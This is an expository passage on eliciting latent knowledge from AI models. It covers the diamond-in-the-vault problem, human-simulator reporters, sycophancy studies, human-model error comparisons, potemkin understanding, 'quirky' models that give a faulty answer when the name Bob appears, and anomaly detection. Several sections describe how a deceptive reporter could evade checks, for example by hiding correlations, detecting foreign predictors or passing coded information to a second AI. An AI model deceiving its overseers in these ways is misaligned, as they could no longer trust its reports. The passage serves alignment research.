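**Inconsistencies across inputs.** A human simulator's answers may look reasonable one at a time but form a strange pattern together. Suppose a robber will take the diamond unless the vault stops them. Some action sequences repeatedly access one location in the computer's memory, which looks harmless to a person, but the predictor has learned that this often corrupts the camera. For these sequences, it assigns a 49% probability to tampering and 1% to a successful defence, so the video will show a diamond about half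 the time.

A person who sees nothing special about the memory access would think tampering and a successful defence equally unlikely beforehand. On seeing a diamond in the video, they would give each explanation a probability of about 50%. So across all these sequences, the human simulator reports tampering in about 25% of cases and a safe diamond in about 25%. It hardly ever reports both, although two unrelated events with these probabilities would coincide in about 6% of cases. The direct translator reports tampering in 49% of cases, a safe diamond in 1%, and both in about 0.5%, as expected for unrelated events. The human simulator's answers are negatively correlated because it infers the cause from the video, and either explanation makes the other unnecessary.

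A penalty for such correlations would favour the direct translator, but a bad reporter could search its own answers for suspicious correlations and adjust those answers. To know which way to adjust them, it would need a model somewhat better than the human one, but not the full predictor. If the predictor is enormous, this could still take less computation than translating honestly. Christiano and colleagues call their argument "very far from watertight" and think some other consistency check might work.

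A direct translator depends on how one particular predictor stores information. It might detect a diamond by testing whether the predictor's 38th and 187th variables are equal, which would produce nonsense with a predictor that stored information differently. A human simulator needs only the actions and the video, so it would work with almost any predictor. Developers could therefore penalise a reporter for working with too many predictors.

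A bad reporter could avoid this penalty by memorising what its own predictor looks like and giving nonsensical answers whenever it detects a different one. It might not have to memorise much, because even a huge predictor can have a short description if it applies the same few physical laws to every atom. Two entrants in the competition proposed also penalising reporters that someone could easily convert to work with other predictors. The Alignment Research Center replied that a bad reporter's workings could be so scrambled that converting it would be as hard as building a new one.

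**Continuity between near-identical worlds.** In a series of thefts, a thief puts a screen showing a false picture in front of the camera. This takes one second in the first theft, and the time halves with each attempt. By the tenth, it takes about two thousandths of a second and happens between two frames of the video. The direct translator gives nearly the same answer about the ninth and tenth attempts. The human simulator reports a theft in each of the first nine but says the diamond is safe in the tenth. Penalizing sudden changes in answers between similar worlds would expose the human simulator.

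For this to work, the developers need a measure of which worlds are similar. Comparing the predictor's internal states may not work. If the predictor describes the world in sentences, adding the word "not" barely changes its internal state but greatly changes the world it describes, so the direct translator would have to change its answers abruptly. A continuous measure of the physical world does not solve the problem either, since a slight change in a ball's momentum can put it in a very different place a few seconds later.

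**Usefulness to a second AI.** Unlike the human simulator's answers, the direct translator's answers distinguish a safe diamond from a well-hidden theft. Training could therefore reward the reporter when its answers help a second AI with some task, such as reconstructing the predictor's internal state. This test is stricter than rewarding any answers that vary with that state, because a bad reporter can use the state as a source of random numbers and make up varied stories that all fit the video.

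The reporter could then pass information to the second AI in code, by varying its wording or through its answers to questions that people can't check. Restricting it to short, consistent answers makes this harder, but the video may still not settle some facts, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon. The reporter could encode information in its answers about those facts and still give the overseer's answer about the diamond.

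Training many reporters and keeping the ones that agree with each other doesn't avoid the problem. If most of the reporters are human simulators, the developers will throw away the direct translators.

Except for the objection to continuity, these counterexamples assume that simulating a person can be much simpler or faster than translating directly from the predictor. A bad reporter can then do extra work to disguise itself and still be simpler or faster than a direct translator. If direct translation is usually simple and fast, many of these counterexamples are no longer convincing.

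### The worst-case standard

Christiano and colleagues organise their research as a game. A "builder" proposes a training method, and a "breaker" describes a possible situation in which it produces a bad reporter. The situation can be unlikely, but the failure must be unambiguous. The reporter must wrongly answer a question that has a clear answer, even though the predictor's calculations depend on the right answer. One such situation is enough to reject the method.

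The standard is this high partly because a method that works on current AI could stop working soon after AI becomes better than people at some important task, leaving little time to find another. Rejecting a method on paper is also much faster than building and testing it. Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at about 50%.

But a counterexample shows only that a method can fail, not that it will fail on the systems people build. Christiano and colleagues accept this, and say that if they had to oversee a powerful AI with little preparation, they would train many reporters with different penalties and data, then reject any plan if even one reporter warned of tampering. They reason that a reporter that does well in training but goes wrong later has probably learned something like human simulation. So when reporters disagree, the one giving an alarming answer that a person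 wouldn't have given is more likely to be right, even if it is outnumbered.

This restores disagreement as a warning sign, but the overseer now looks for it among the reporters. It works only if at least one reporter detects the problem, and it fails if the developers reward reporters for alarming answers or for differing from one another. Christiano and colleagues thought it plausible that this approach would handle ontology mismatch in practice, but expected it to break down for models large enough to carry out their own internal optimisation. A later approach, anomaly detection, looks for cases in which a model's internal activity differs from its activity on a trusted set of cases.

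Experiments have since tested whether models can learn to give truthful answers without reliable human labels. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) presented a training method that uses no external labels, so the model has no human labelling mistakes to copy. The method worked as well as training on correct labels for TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. On a third dataset, about helpfulness and harmlessness, it beat training on labels from human annotators.

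However, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, argued that the usual test sets are too easy. In those sets, truth is the most prominent difference between the answers, true and false answers are balanced, and every question has a well-defined answer. The researchers built datasets without these properties and found that no technique reliably did well on any of them. They also tried methods that train on easy questions and test on hard ones, which is how the developers train the reporter in the vault. Combining techniques only partly helped. The overseer's likely beliefs could be more prominent than the truth, and a method that looks for the most prominent difference might then find a human simulator.

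### Training on approval

Developers train real AI models on human judgments. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and further training makes the preferred kind more likely. Oktar and colleagues point out that this amounts to training the model to disagree less with the people who judge it. They warn that models could end up with very different concepts from ours and no ability to express disagreement, which would make the difference undetectable. They compare this to the "spiral of silence" in political science, where people living under oppression stop voicing dissent. They see the challenge as training models that can still express disagreement and remain useful.

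Sycophancy, in which a model bends its answers towards a user's view, is a measurable form of this problem. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested whether preference training is its main cause, using three small open models whose developers had released a copy from each stage of training. Such a model first learns to predict text (pre-training), then to imitate selected answers to requests (instruction tuning), and then to favour preferred answers over rejected ones (preference training).

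The researchers gave each copy three tests. In the first, the model answered mathematical and medical questions, and a simulated user objected with increasingly forceful arguments. The score was how often the model switched from a correct answer to a wrong one. The second measured how often the model sided with a user who described their background and beliefs and asked which of two positions it supported. The third measured how often the model validated users seeking advice, avoided direct guidance or accepted their assumptions. Other language models graded the answers.

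| Test | Model | Pre-training (%) | Instruction tuning (%) | Preference training (%) | Final model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up a correct answer | SmolLM3 | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| | OLMo 3 | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| | Tülu 3 | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Takes the user's side | SmolLM3 | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| | OLMo 3 | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| | Tülu 3 | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
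| Validates or avoids challenging the user | SmolLM3 | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| | OLMo 3 | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| | Tülu 3 | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. Most of the sycophancy was already present after instruction tuning. The largest later increase, from 81.8% to 93.5% for OLMo 3 on the second test, came after an extra stage that rewards answers a program can verify. Skipping preference training would therefore not have eliminated the sycophancy in these models.

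This weakens the claim that preference training is the main cause, but not the broader warning about suppressed disagreement, because instruction tuning also teaches a model to reproduce answers that somebody selected. The tests measure deference to a view the user has stated. A human simulator doesn't need a stated view, because it works out what the overseer will conclude from what the overseer can see. Asking for the model's prediction before revealing the overseer's opinion would therefore reduce ordinary sycophancy but wouldn't stop a human simulator.

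Sycophancy also varies greatly between models. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) tested three small open models on multiple-choice exam questions. When the user pushed back without offering an argument or alternative answer, Gemma 2 changed its answer on 0.8% of the questions that passed the researchers' screening, Mistral on 10.7% and Llama 3.1 on 38.6%. All three models were more likely to agree with a wrong opinion when the user repeated it over several rounds than when the user stated it once.

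A high rate of agreement isn't always a fault, since the user may be right. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) first marks whether each of the user's claims is valid, so that the grader can tell deserved agreement from sycophancy. It also cites a comparison in which AI systems approved of users' actions more often than humans did, even when those actions were unsafe or unethical.

A sycophantic model may still tell people things they don't expect to hear. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) asked 1,500 participants to make decisions from a set of 30 tasks, such as investing money or forecasting the stock market. Participants first said which way they were leaning, and some then discussed the decision with a chatbot. The chatbot gave 63% more arguments for the participant's leaning than against it. Even so, participants who had leaned in opposite directions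 ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than those without a chatbot. Conlon and Schwardmann also surveyed 249 researchers, 82% of whom had predicted that the advice would push people further apart.

When the researchers prompted the chatbot to be more sycophantic, it brought people together less, but it still didn't leave them further apart than they were without a chatbot. The researchers also sent opening messages from the tasks to 102 other models, which were on average about as sycophantic as the standard chatbot. Newer models were no more sycophantic than older ones. The chatbot's arguments were slanted, but they contained information that participants could use. A perfect human simulator would be much worse for an overseer, because its answer would only repeat what the overseer would have concluded anyway.

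### Training past the human simulator

One proposal in the 2022 competition was to train a model on the judgments of increasingly careful evaluators and hope that it would extrapolate to the judgments of a perfect one. The Alignment Research Center objected that the model might learn to imitate an evaluator only slightly better than the best one in training. Labelling each judgment with the quality of its evaluator would discourage this, but no judgment in training would have the label "perfect", so the model could respond to that label in almost any way.

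Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, tried a version of this idea. During training, they told a small language model how its answers would be evaluated. They then asked it to answer for a stricter evaluator than any it had encountered. In one experiment, the model had to say whether a user's answer to a simple addition problem was correct. If the user was wrong, the model received a reward of 1 for saying so and a reward of s, which ranged from 0.5 to 1.5 in training, for agreeing. A label told the model how suggestible the evaluator was. In the final test, the label described an evaluator who couldn't be swayed at all.

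A model trained without labels accepted 47.9% of wrong answers. With labels, the average fell to 21.6%, and overall accuracy rose from 51.5% to 73.8%. Randomly shuffled labels barely changed the sycophancy rate, so the improvement depended on the information in the labels. But the model remained sycophantic in three of the nine training runs.

Another experiment used a model trained on politically slanted articles, each labelled with its slant. When asked for unbiased writing, this model gave even-handed answers 64.8% of the time, compared with 49.8% for a model trained without the labels. The original model, which was not trained on the slanted articles, gave even-handed answers 82.0% of the time. The labels therefore offset only part of the drop caused by the slanted training.

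The addition experiment shows that a model can sometimes extrapolate to a stricter evaluator, but its training relied on information that nobody has in the vault example. The researchers knew every correct sum, and whenever s was below 1, the model got more reward for telling the truth than for agreeing with a mistake. The developers couldn't set up such a reward for a theft that no person can detect, because they wouldn't know which answer was true.

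## Experiments comparing people and models on the same items

When researchers show people and image-recognition models the same pictures, the two often fail on different ones. A perfect human simulator would make every mistake its overseer makes, and these models are far from that. The pattern of failures is evidence about whether people and models sort pictures by the same rule.

### Error consistency

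Suppose a person and a model each label 200 photographs, and each gets 180 right. Their mistakes could be on the same 20 photographs or on different ones. *Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) introduced a measure of this overlap called error consistency, which counts how often both are right or both are wrong on the same photograph.

Some matching marks are inevitable. If the parties have accuracies p1 and p2 and their errors are unrelated, we should expect them to get the same mark on this share of the items:

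expected agreement = p1p2 + (1 − p1)(1 − p2)

The first term covers items that both get right, and the second covers items that both get wrong. Error consistency, written κ, is the agreement beyond this level as a share of the most that was possible:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Two parties who are each 90% accurate should agree on 0.81 + 0.01 = 82% of items by chance. If they actually agree on 85%, κ is 0.03/0.18, or about 0.17. On the 200 photographs, each party made 20 mistakes, and both got five of the same photographs wrong, compared with two expected by chance. A κ of 1 means that they fail on exactly the same items, 0 means that they share as many failures as chance would produce, and a negative κ means that they share fewer.

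With so few mistakes to compare, κ is unstable. A sixth shared mistake would have raised it from 0.17 to 0.22. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) calculated confidence intervals for such scores and concluded that the gap between people and machines is probably real, but that the measure is too noisy to show which of several models is closest to people.

Error consistency also needs an answer key that comes from neither the person nor the model. If the delivery company treats its clerk's verdicts as the truth, the clerk's accuracy is 100% by definition. Observed and expected agreement then both equal the model's accuracy, so κ is 0 for any model that makes a mistake, whatever rule it follows. An overseer can use the measure only where there is another way to find the correct answer, such as opening the box.

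Geirhos and colleagues compared 16 convolutional neural networks, a standard type of image-recognition model, with people from an earlier experiment, who saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose one of 16 categories. In the largest test, ten people judged 1,280 pictures that combined the shape of one object with the surface texture of another. The average κ was 0.33 between two people and 0.07 between people and ResNet-50, a widely used network.

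CORnet-S, a network modelled on the brain's visual system, was no closer to people, with a κ of 0.07, but its κ with ResNet-50 was 0.71. AlexNet, a much older network from 2012, had a κ of 0.08 with people. These networks differed greatly in design but shared many mistakes that people did not make.

The gap was narrower for silhouettes, where the more accurate networks' errors were also more human-like. For line drawings and pictures with mixed shapes and textures, the more accurate networks' errors were no more human-like than those of the less accurate ones. For ordinary photographs, they were slightly less human-like, although only two people took part in that test.

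A κ of 0.07 is hard to interpret without the human baseline of 0.33. People presumably share the concept of a car, but their errors still differ considerably, because one person blinks or looks at a different part of the picture. *LAION-C* (2025) tested newer vision models on unusual images and reported κ values between 0.15 and 0.45 for models compared with people. But it collected only one human response per image, so its data can't show how consistent two people would have been with each other.

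Geirhos and colleagues argue that consistent errors are necessary for a shared strategy but not sufficient, so even a high κ would not prove that two parties use the same rule. They give the example of two programs that sort a list by different methods but always produce the same result.

Error consistency also does not take into account which wrong answer each party gives. Xu, Bikakis and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Error Alignment for Decision-Making Systems*, imagine two systems that both fail to recognise bears, one calling them cats and the other calling them books. Their κ would be high although their mistakes are very different. They therefore proposed a second measure, misclassification agreement, which compares the labels two parties gave only on the items both got wrong. If the parties chose the same wrong label for 40% of these items, and chance would produce 10%, the score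 is (0.40 − 0.10)/(1 − 0.10), or 0.33. Pairs of people and pairs of models tended to score higher than person-model pairs.

The specific wrong answers that people and models choose are often a better clue to a concept mismatch than whether they get the same items wrong. A teacher learns little from seeing two pupils get the same question wrong, but if both keep choosing the same wrong option, they may share a misconception.

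### How difficulty changes the comparison

These measures are not very informative when people or models make almost no mistakes, so researchers often distort the pictures. But it is not obvious how much blur is equivalent to a given loss of contrast. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, solved this problem by ranking distortions by how hard people found them.

They used existing data on people's recognition of 16 kinds of object. For each distortion, they converted people's accuracy into log-odds, ln(accuracy/(1 − accuracy)), and calculated how far the average fell below the average for undistorted pictures, in standard deviations of the undistorted scores. The undistorted average was 2.14 (about 89% accuracy), and the standard deviation was 0.28. A distortion that reduced accuracy to 70% would therefore score about −4.6, whether it blurred the picture or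 added noise.

The scores fell into four groups, and the researchers compared the errors of 31 models with people's errors in each group. The models included convolutional networks; vision transformers, which divide a picture into patches and relate the patches to one another; and vision-language models, which learn from pictures paired with text.

| Difficulty for people | How people respond | Models with the most human-like errors |
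|---|---|---|
| Reference: little or no distortion | They make few mistakes | Too few errors for a firm comparison |
| Near: moderate distortion | They tend to fail on the same pictures | Vision-language models and convolutional networks |
| Far: severe distortion | Their errors become more individual | Vision-language models and vision transformers |
| Extreme: almost nothing recognisable | They guess | No meaningful comparison |

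Vision transformers were often more accurate than convolutional networks on clear pictures, but their errors were the least human-like under moderate distortion. Under severe distortion, their errors were more human-like than those of convolutional networks, whose error consistency with people fell almost to zero on heavily blurred or noisy pictures.

Xu and colleagues suggest that convolutional networks may match people on the easier pictures while relying on different features. Texture and shape usually go together in a photograph, so people and networks can give the same answers even if one relies on texture and the other on shape. Severe distortion separates the two features. An overseer who saw only moderately distorted pictures would therefore be misled about how these networks behave on worse ones. The types of model differed in training as well as design, so the experiment can't show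 that design caused the pattern.

No model's errors matched people's errors as closely as people's errors matched each other. But under moderate distortion, several models came close to the human baseline on misclassification agreement. Some distorted pictures apparently contain misleading features that lead people and models to the same wrong answer. When contrast was reduced, however, people and models often failed on the same pictures but gave them different wrong labels.

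The comparison is uninformative for the extreme group because guesses don't reveal people's concepts. People did no better than chance under 11 of the 65 distortions. Someone guessing among 16 categories is right one time in 16, so two people guessing independently will both be right or both be wrong about 88% of the time, and nearly always both wrong. The agreement expected by chance is also 88%, so κ is about 0. Two people with identical concepts would therefore have about the same κ as a person and a model with nothing in common. Xu and colleagues excluded this group and warn that earlier work, which averaged it with the others, may have reached unsound conclusions.

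### Images built to make models disagree

Natural pictures may not reveal a mismatch at any level of difficulty. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2020), in *Controversial Stimuli*, give the example of a network that distinguishes pets from wild animals by traces the camera leaves in the picture. Owners usually photograph pets with phones, while professionals photograph wild animals with more expensive cameras. The network would nearly always be right, but its concept of a pet would have nothing to do with animals. A less accurate network that looked at the animals could be much closer to the human concept.

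Golan and colleagues proposed testing people on "controversial stimuli", inputs that two models classify in clearly different ways. If one model labels an image as a 7 and the other labels it as a 3, any human answer is evidence against at least one of the models.

A program makes such an image by starting with random noise and repeatedly adjusting it to raise a score. In its simplest form, the score is the lower of two probabilities: the one model A gives to "7" and the one model B gives to "3". If these are 0.95 and 0.60, the score is 0.60, and the program can raise it only by finding changes that increase model B's probability. The program doesn't use the right answer, which people supply afterwards.

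The researchers first tested nine models that classify handwritten digits. Thirty people looked at 720 controversial images and 100 ordinary ones, and rated how likely each image was to contain each digit. In a second experiment, the researchers tested seven models that classify small photographs, using ratings from another 60 people. The models that predicted people's ratings best had learned what images in each category look like, not only how to tell the categories apart. But in both experiments, other people's average ratings predicted a person's ratings better than any model did.

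When both models in a pair had learned only to tell categories apart, the program often produced images that looked meaningless to people. These images show a difference between people and models, since people don't confidently see a 7 in a meaningless pattern. They reveal less about where the boundary between two categories lies, because such models learn mainly to tell the categories apart, not to recognise images that belong to none of them. One digit model had also trained on varied images that weren't digits, but it still detected digits in meaningless patterns.

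### The 2026 experiment with robust classifiers

In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) avoided most of this problem by searching only among pictures that an image generator could produce. All the resulting pictures contained something that looked like an object, although some were hard to identify.

The researchers tested "robust" classifiers. Changes to a picture that are too small for a person to notice can make an ordinary classifier change its answer, and developers train robust classifiers to resist such changes. Earlier work had found that these classifiers resemble human vision in some ways, so they were good candidates for sharing human categories.

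The researchers used four leading robust classifiers and eight categories of animals and vehicles, such as lions, race cars and container ships. They searched for images that two classifiers would put in different categories. In each of up to 500 rounds, the program generated 22 candidates, scored how strongly each divided the two classifiers, and moved its search towards the most divisive. The final set contained 1,008 images, three for each combination of the six pairs of classifiers and 56 ordered pairs of categories.

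Sixty participants each judged 168 images, and every image received ten judgments. For each image, they chose between the two categories the classifiers had disagreed on and said whether they were certain, hesitating or guessing. They didn't know where the two options came from.

| What the researchers compared with a participant's choice | Share of choices that matched |
|---|---|
| Each of the four classifiers, on images designed to divide it from another | 48.6–51.3% |
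| The majority of the other nine participants, on the same images | 85.0–86.8% |
| Each of the four classifiers, on images designed to divide two of the others | 64.6–72.0% |
| 17 further robust classifiers, on all images (average) | 67.3% |
| Another individual participant, on all images (average) | 81.3% |

Confusing images don't explain the low scores in the top row. Even when all ten participants gave the same answer, the four classifiers matched it only 45.3–54.5% of the time. When participants said they were certain, the classifiers matched 48.0–52.6% of their choices, while the majority answer among the other participants matched at least 92.6%. A finer analysis that accounted for the confidence of both people and classifiers found a weak positive relationship for two of the four classifiers.

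The four classifiers' scores had to average about 50% whatever people chose, because the two targeted classifiers gave opposite answers to each image, so every choice matched one of them and contradicted the other. The experiment could still have found one classifier much closer to people than the rest, but none stood out. When Reznik and colleagues simulated participants who shared one classifier's categories, that classifier matched 85.5–87.9% of their choices, so the other three must have averaged about 38%.

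The 17 further classifiers are better evidence of a general gap, because the researchers didn't use them to create or select the images, so nothing forced their scores towards 50%. They matched between 60.7% and 73.2% of participants' choices, and neither larger nor more robust classifiers did reliably better. They also matched one another only 67.2% of the time, so they didn't all share one non-human way of sorting the images. That figure may be low partly because the researchers searched for images on which classifiers of this kind disagree.

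The table contains two human baselines, one for how often the majority of the other participants predicts a person's answer and one for how often two people agree. Suppose eight of ten people call an image a lion and two call it a race car. The majority of the other nine predicts eight of the ten answers, or 80%, but only 29 of the 45 possible pairs of people agree, or 64%. A majority cancels out individual quirks, so it is a demanding standard for a single model. Agreement between pairs is the fairer baseline for testing whether a model could pass for one more participant. On that measure, the classifiers agree with people 67.3% of the time and people agree with each other 81.3% of the time, a gap of 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 11.9 to 16.0).

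Participants could choose only between two categories, so someone who preferred "lion" to "container ship" might not have called the picture a lion if given other options. The results show that people and classifiers divide these images differently, but not that people would use the chosen label unprompted.

### From optimised images to ordinary ones

None of these percentages estimates how often a classifier would disagree with people in everyday use. The clerk and the model at the delivery company agree on 980 of 1,000 parcels, so they disagree on 2%. If someone collected only the other 20 parcels, the disagreement rate would be 100%. Both rates would be correct, and the second would reveal more about their rules, but it couldn't be used to predict the number of disputes next week. The four robust classifiers choose the correct category out of 1,000 for 71–80% of ordinary photographs.

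The best model on images optimised to be controversial may not be the best on ordinary ones. In their 2020 experiments, Golan and colleagues found that the digit model that best predicted people's ratings overall did worse than several others on ordinary digits. For small photographs, a network first trained on a larger photograph collection best predicted people's answers to ordinary images, but it was not the best overall. An overseer whose model will be used only on ordinary images could therefore choose the wrong model by relying on controversial ones.

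Ordinary images can also fail to show which model is closest to people. Golan, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Distinguishing representational geometries with controversial stimuli*, compared six networks that had the same design but different training with people's judgments of how different two faces looked. No network did significantly better than all the others on randomly chosen faces, or on a set that the researchers had spaced evenly from similar to dissimilar. On faces optimised to make the networks disagree, one network was clearly closest to people, and a second optimised set gave the same result. That network had an advantage because it was trained on faces from the same generator that produced the test images. The researchers call such images a "magnifying glass" and recommend using them to compare models, not to grade a model on an absolute scale.

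In the 2026 experiment, each of the four classifiers matched people about half the time on images aimed at it, but 65–72% of the time on images aimed at the others. The search for these images had apparently found quirks of individual classifiers as well as a broader difference from people. People may have similar quirks, but researchers can't easily test thousands of images on one person to find them, so comparing targeted classifiers with untargeted people is somewhat unfair to the classifiers.

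How much an overseer should worry about optimised images depends on where the model's inputs come from. Nobody chooses ordinary parcels to make a clerk and a model disagree. But a fraudster might look for damage that the model misses, and the AI in the vault searches for plans whose results look good on camera. Such searches can find cases where two rules differ, even if those cases would almost never arise by chance.

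### Variation among people

These comparisons all assume that human answers are reasonably stable, but answers about words may be less stable than they seem. Marti and colleagues tested whether people repeat their own answers and estimated how many versions of a common concept exist among the people who use it.

Each participant answered 36 similarity questions about one of ten animals or one of ten American politicians. The researchers used a statistical method to group people who gave similar answers. The method allowed for the about 12% of answers that people changed when asked again, and it added groups only when the answers gave clear evidence for them. With samples of up to 100 people per word, it found 5 to 13 groups for each animal and 9 to 19 for each politician.

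Some versions of a concept may be too rare to appear in a small sample. To estimate how many were missing, the researchers borrowed a method that ecologists use to count unseen species. If many species turn up only once in a survey, there are probably others that nobody has caught yet. In its basic form, the estimate is:

total = S + ((n − 1)/n) × f1²/(2 × f2)

Here S is the number of versions found among n people, f1 is the number held by only one person, and f2 is the number held by exactly two. If 100 people hold ten versions, four of them held by only one person and two by exactly two, the estimated total is about 14. Using an extension of this formula, Marti and colleagues concluded that at least ten to thirty versions exist even for common nouns.

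Many of these versions are rare, so the chance that two random people share one is more informative. That chance ranged from 14% to 70% for the animals and from 13% to 33% for the politicians. In a second experiment, 1,000 people judged whether adjectives applied to the same animals and politicians, and the numbers of groups were similar. Nearly everyone agreed that seals are slippery and don't have feathers, but people disagreed about whether seals are graceful.

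The paper reports that two random people agree 50% of the time on average, and only 33% of the time for some words. The figures can't both be plain agreement rates, because on a question with two possible answers, random pairs agree at least about half the time, however opinion is divided. An even split gives 50% agreement, and a 90 to 10 split gives 82%. The groups are therefore better evidence of variation.

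The groups also don't show that people would sort animals differently. Two people can disagree about whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin, or about whether seals are graceful, and still agree on which animals are finches and which are seals. If a concept is a rule for sorting cases, some of this variation is in what people associate with a concept, not in the concept itself. That variation matters to an overseer when the task depends on those associations, for example if a model has to suggest the nearest substitute for something that is out of stock.

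Where people's concepts differ, a model's disagreement with one overseer may only mean that the model has learned another person's concept. Comparing the model with an average person doesn't solve this, because no clerk uses the average rule if half of all clerks go by the box and half go by the contents.

### Defining a concept and misapplying it

People who can define a concept can usually apply it, so teachers accept a good definition as evidence of understanding. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* tested whether language models can also apply the concepts they can define.

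The paper represents an interpretation of a concept as a function f that assigns 1 to examples that fit and 0 to those that don't. The correct interpretation is f*. A "keystone" is a small set of questions that a person can answer correctly only by using f*. A model has "potemkin understanding" if it answers every question in the keystone correctly but its f differs from f* on other examples. The name comes from Potemkin villages, which were façades with no houses behind them.

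A person who believes that a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will give the wrong definition and write haikus with the same mistake. The researchers found a different pattern in GPT-4o. It correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme but failed to produce a rhyme when completing a poem in that scheme. When asked whether the words rhymed, it correctly said they didn't.

The researchers tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as slant rhyme, strict dominance and the sunk cost fallacy. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. The researchers then gave them three kinds of task on the concepts they had defined correctly:

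- Classification: deciding whether something is an example of the concept. The average potemkin rate was 0.55 on a scale where 1 is guessing, which means that a little over a quarter of the answers were wrong.
- Generation: producing an example that meets certain constraints. The models failed 40% of the time.
- Editing: changing something so that it becomes, or stops being, an example. The models again failed 40% of the time.

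A single definition may be too easy a test, so the researchers also required several correct classifications before crediting a model with understanding. Models that met this requirement did only modestly better on further questions.

These failures have at least two explanations. A model might consistently follow a different rule, which would be a concept mismatch, or it might follow no stable rule. To tell these apart, the researchers asked each model to produce an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked it in a fresh conversation whether that output was an example. They scored the contradictions from 0 to 1, where 1 again means no better than guessing.

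GPT-4o scored 0.64, so it contradicted itself about a third of the time. DeepSeek-R1 scored only 0.04, although it failed 39% of the generation tasks and 52% of the editing tasks. DeepSeek-R1's results are consistent with a stable rule that differs from the human one, while GPT-4o's look more like unstable use of the concept. An overseer could learn a stable rule and predict where it will go wrong, but an unstable model may give different answers to the same question.

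A stable pattern of failure might also come from a weak skill. A model can have an accurate concept of rhyme and still be bad at writing verse under constraints. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites a test in which GPT-4 decoded a simple code correctly 51% of the time when the solution was a probable sentence, but only 13% when it was improbable. The decoding rule was the same in both cases, so it didn't cause the difference. The paper also cites evidence that models' concepts can match people's, since models trained only on text arrange colour words in much the same way as human perception arranges colours.

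The potemkin experiment lacks the human baseline that gives the image experiments much of their value. The researchers argue from examples that people who understood the concepts wouldn't make these mistakes, but they didn't measure how often people fail the same tasks. This matters most for the psychological biases, where the classification task relied on experts' judgments of which biases 40 online forum posts showed. People may well disagree about such cases. The seven models date from 2024 and early 2025, so their failure rates are a poor guide to those of current models.

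In all of these experiments, the researchers had to infer a model's rule from its answers. They had no independent record of the rule that could show whether a failure came from a different concept, a weak skill or chance.

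## Experiments with a mismatch built in on purpose

Researchers can avoid this problem by training a model to follow a wrong rule they chose. They then know which answers came from that rule, so they can measure how well a detector finds them. At the delivery company, an engineer could train the model to judge parcels from one depot by dents and all others by broken contents. A good detector built by a colleague who doesn't know about the depot should single out that depot's parcels, including those on which both rules give the same answer.

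### Alice and Bob

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, trained models in this way. Each "quirky" model answers questions that have two possible answers. When the name Alice appears in the question, the model gives the correct answer as best it can. When the name is Bob, it follows a faulty rule. The researchers wrote 12 sets of questions, each with its own faulty rule, and trained eight open models on each set. These are five of the rules:

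| Question | Rule the model follows for Bob |
|---|---|
| Is this city in the northern hemisphere? | Is it in the eastern hemisphere? |
| Is this city the capital of its region? | Is it the region's largest city? |
| Is this review positive? | Does it contain a word from a list of 2,000 positive words? |
| Does the first sentence imply or contradict the second? | Does the second sentence contain a negative word such as "not"? |
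| Is this sum correct? | Is its first digit one too high? |

Bob's answers are often right. Cairo is north of the equator and east of Greenwich, so the model's answer is yes for both Alice and Bob. Lima is neither, so the answer is no for both. An overseer who asked only about these two cities would find no disagreement, but asking about New York or Sydney would reveal the faulty rule.

The researchers wanted plausible mistakes, not random errors or reversed answers. The rule about negative words, for example, copies a flaw that earlier researchers found in a real dataset.

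Mallen and colleagues first tested whether the correct answer was still present inside the model when it answered for Bob. They used probes, simple classifiers that read the numbers a model computes between receiving a question and answering it. They trained the probes on questions for Alice and then applied them to questions for Bob. For Alice, the truth and the answer the model is about to give are the same, so a probe could learn to report either one, much like the two reporters in the vault.

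In the models' middle layers, the probes' outputs usually still matched the truth for Bob. Each probe's score is its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random case it should detect above a random case it shouldn't, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect method scores 1. The best type of probe, trained only on easy questions for Alice, scored 0.79 on hard questions for Bob. A probe trained on Bob's own answers scored 0.53, and one trained on correct answers for Alice scored 0.87, so the best type closed about three quarters of the gap between them. The models had therefore kept the correct concept while using a different one to answer.

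### Looking for the normal reason

A probe still has to translate the model's internal activity into an answer. In 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) proposed a method that might not need a translation. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* explains it using the diamond in the vault:

1. Collect trusted cases in which the diamond looks safe on camera and really is safe.
2. Find out why the model's calculations lead it to predict a diamond on camera in these cases. The reason might be that the camera receives light from a stable arrangement of atoms.
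3. In a new case where the model also predicts a diamond on camera, check whether the same reason applies.

If a thief swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of video, the picture stays the same but the original arrangement of atoms is gone. The normal reason for the picture showing a diamond no longer applies, so the overseer gets a warning without having to know how the model represents diamonds. This method looks for unusual processing, which can occur even when the input looks normal, whereas ordinary anomaly detection looks for unusual inputs.

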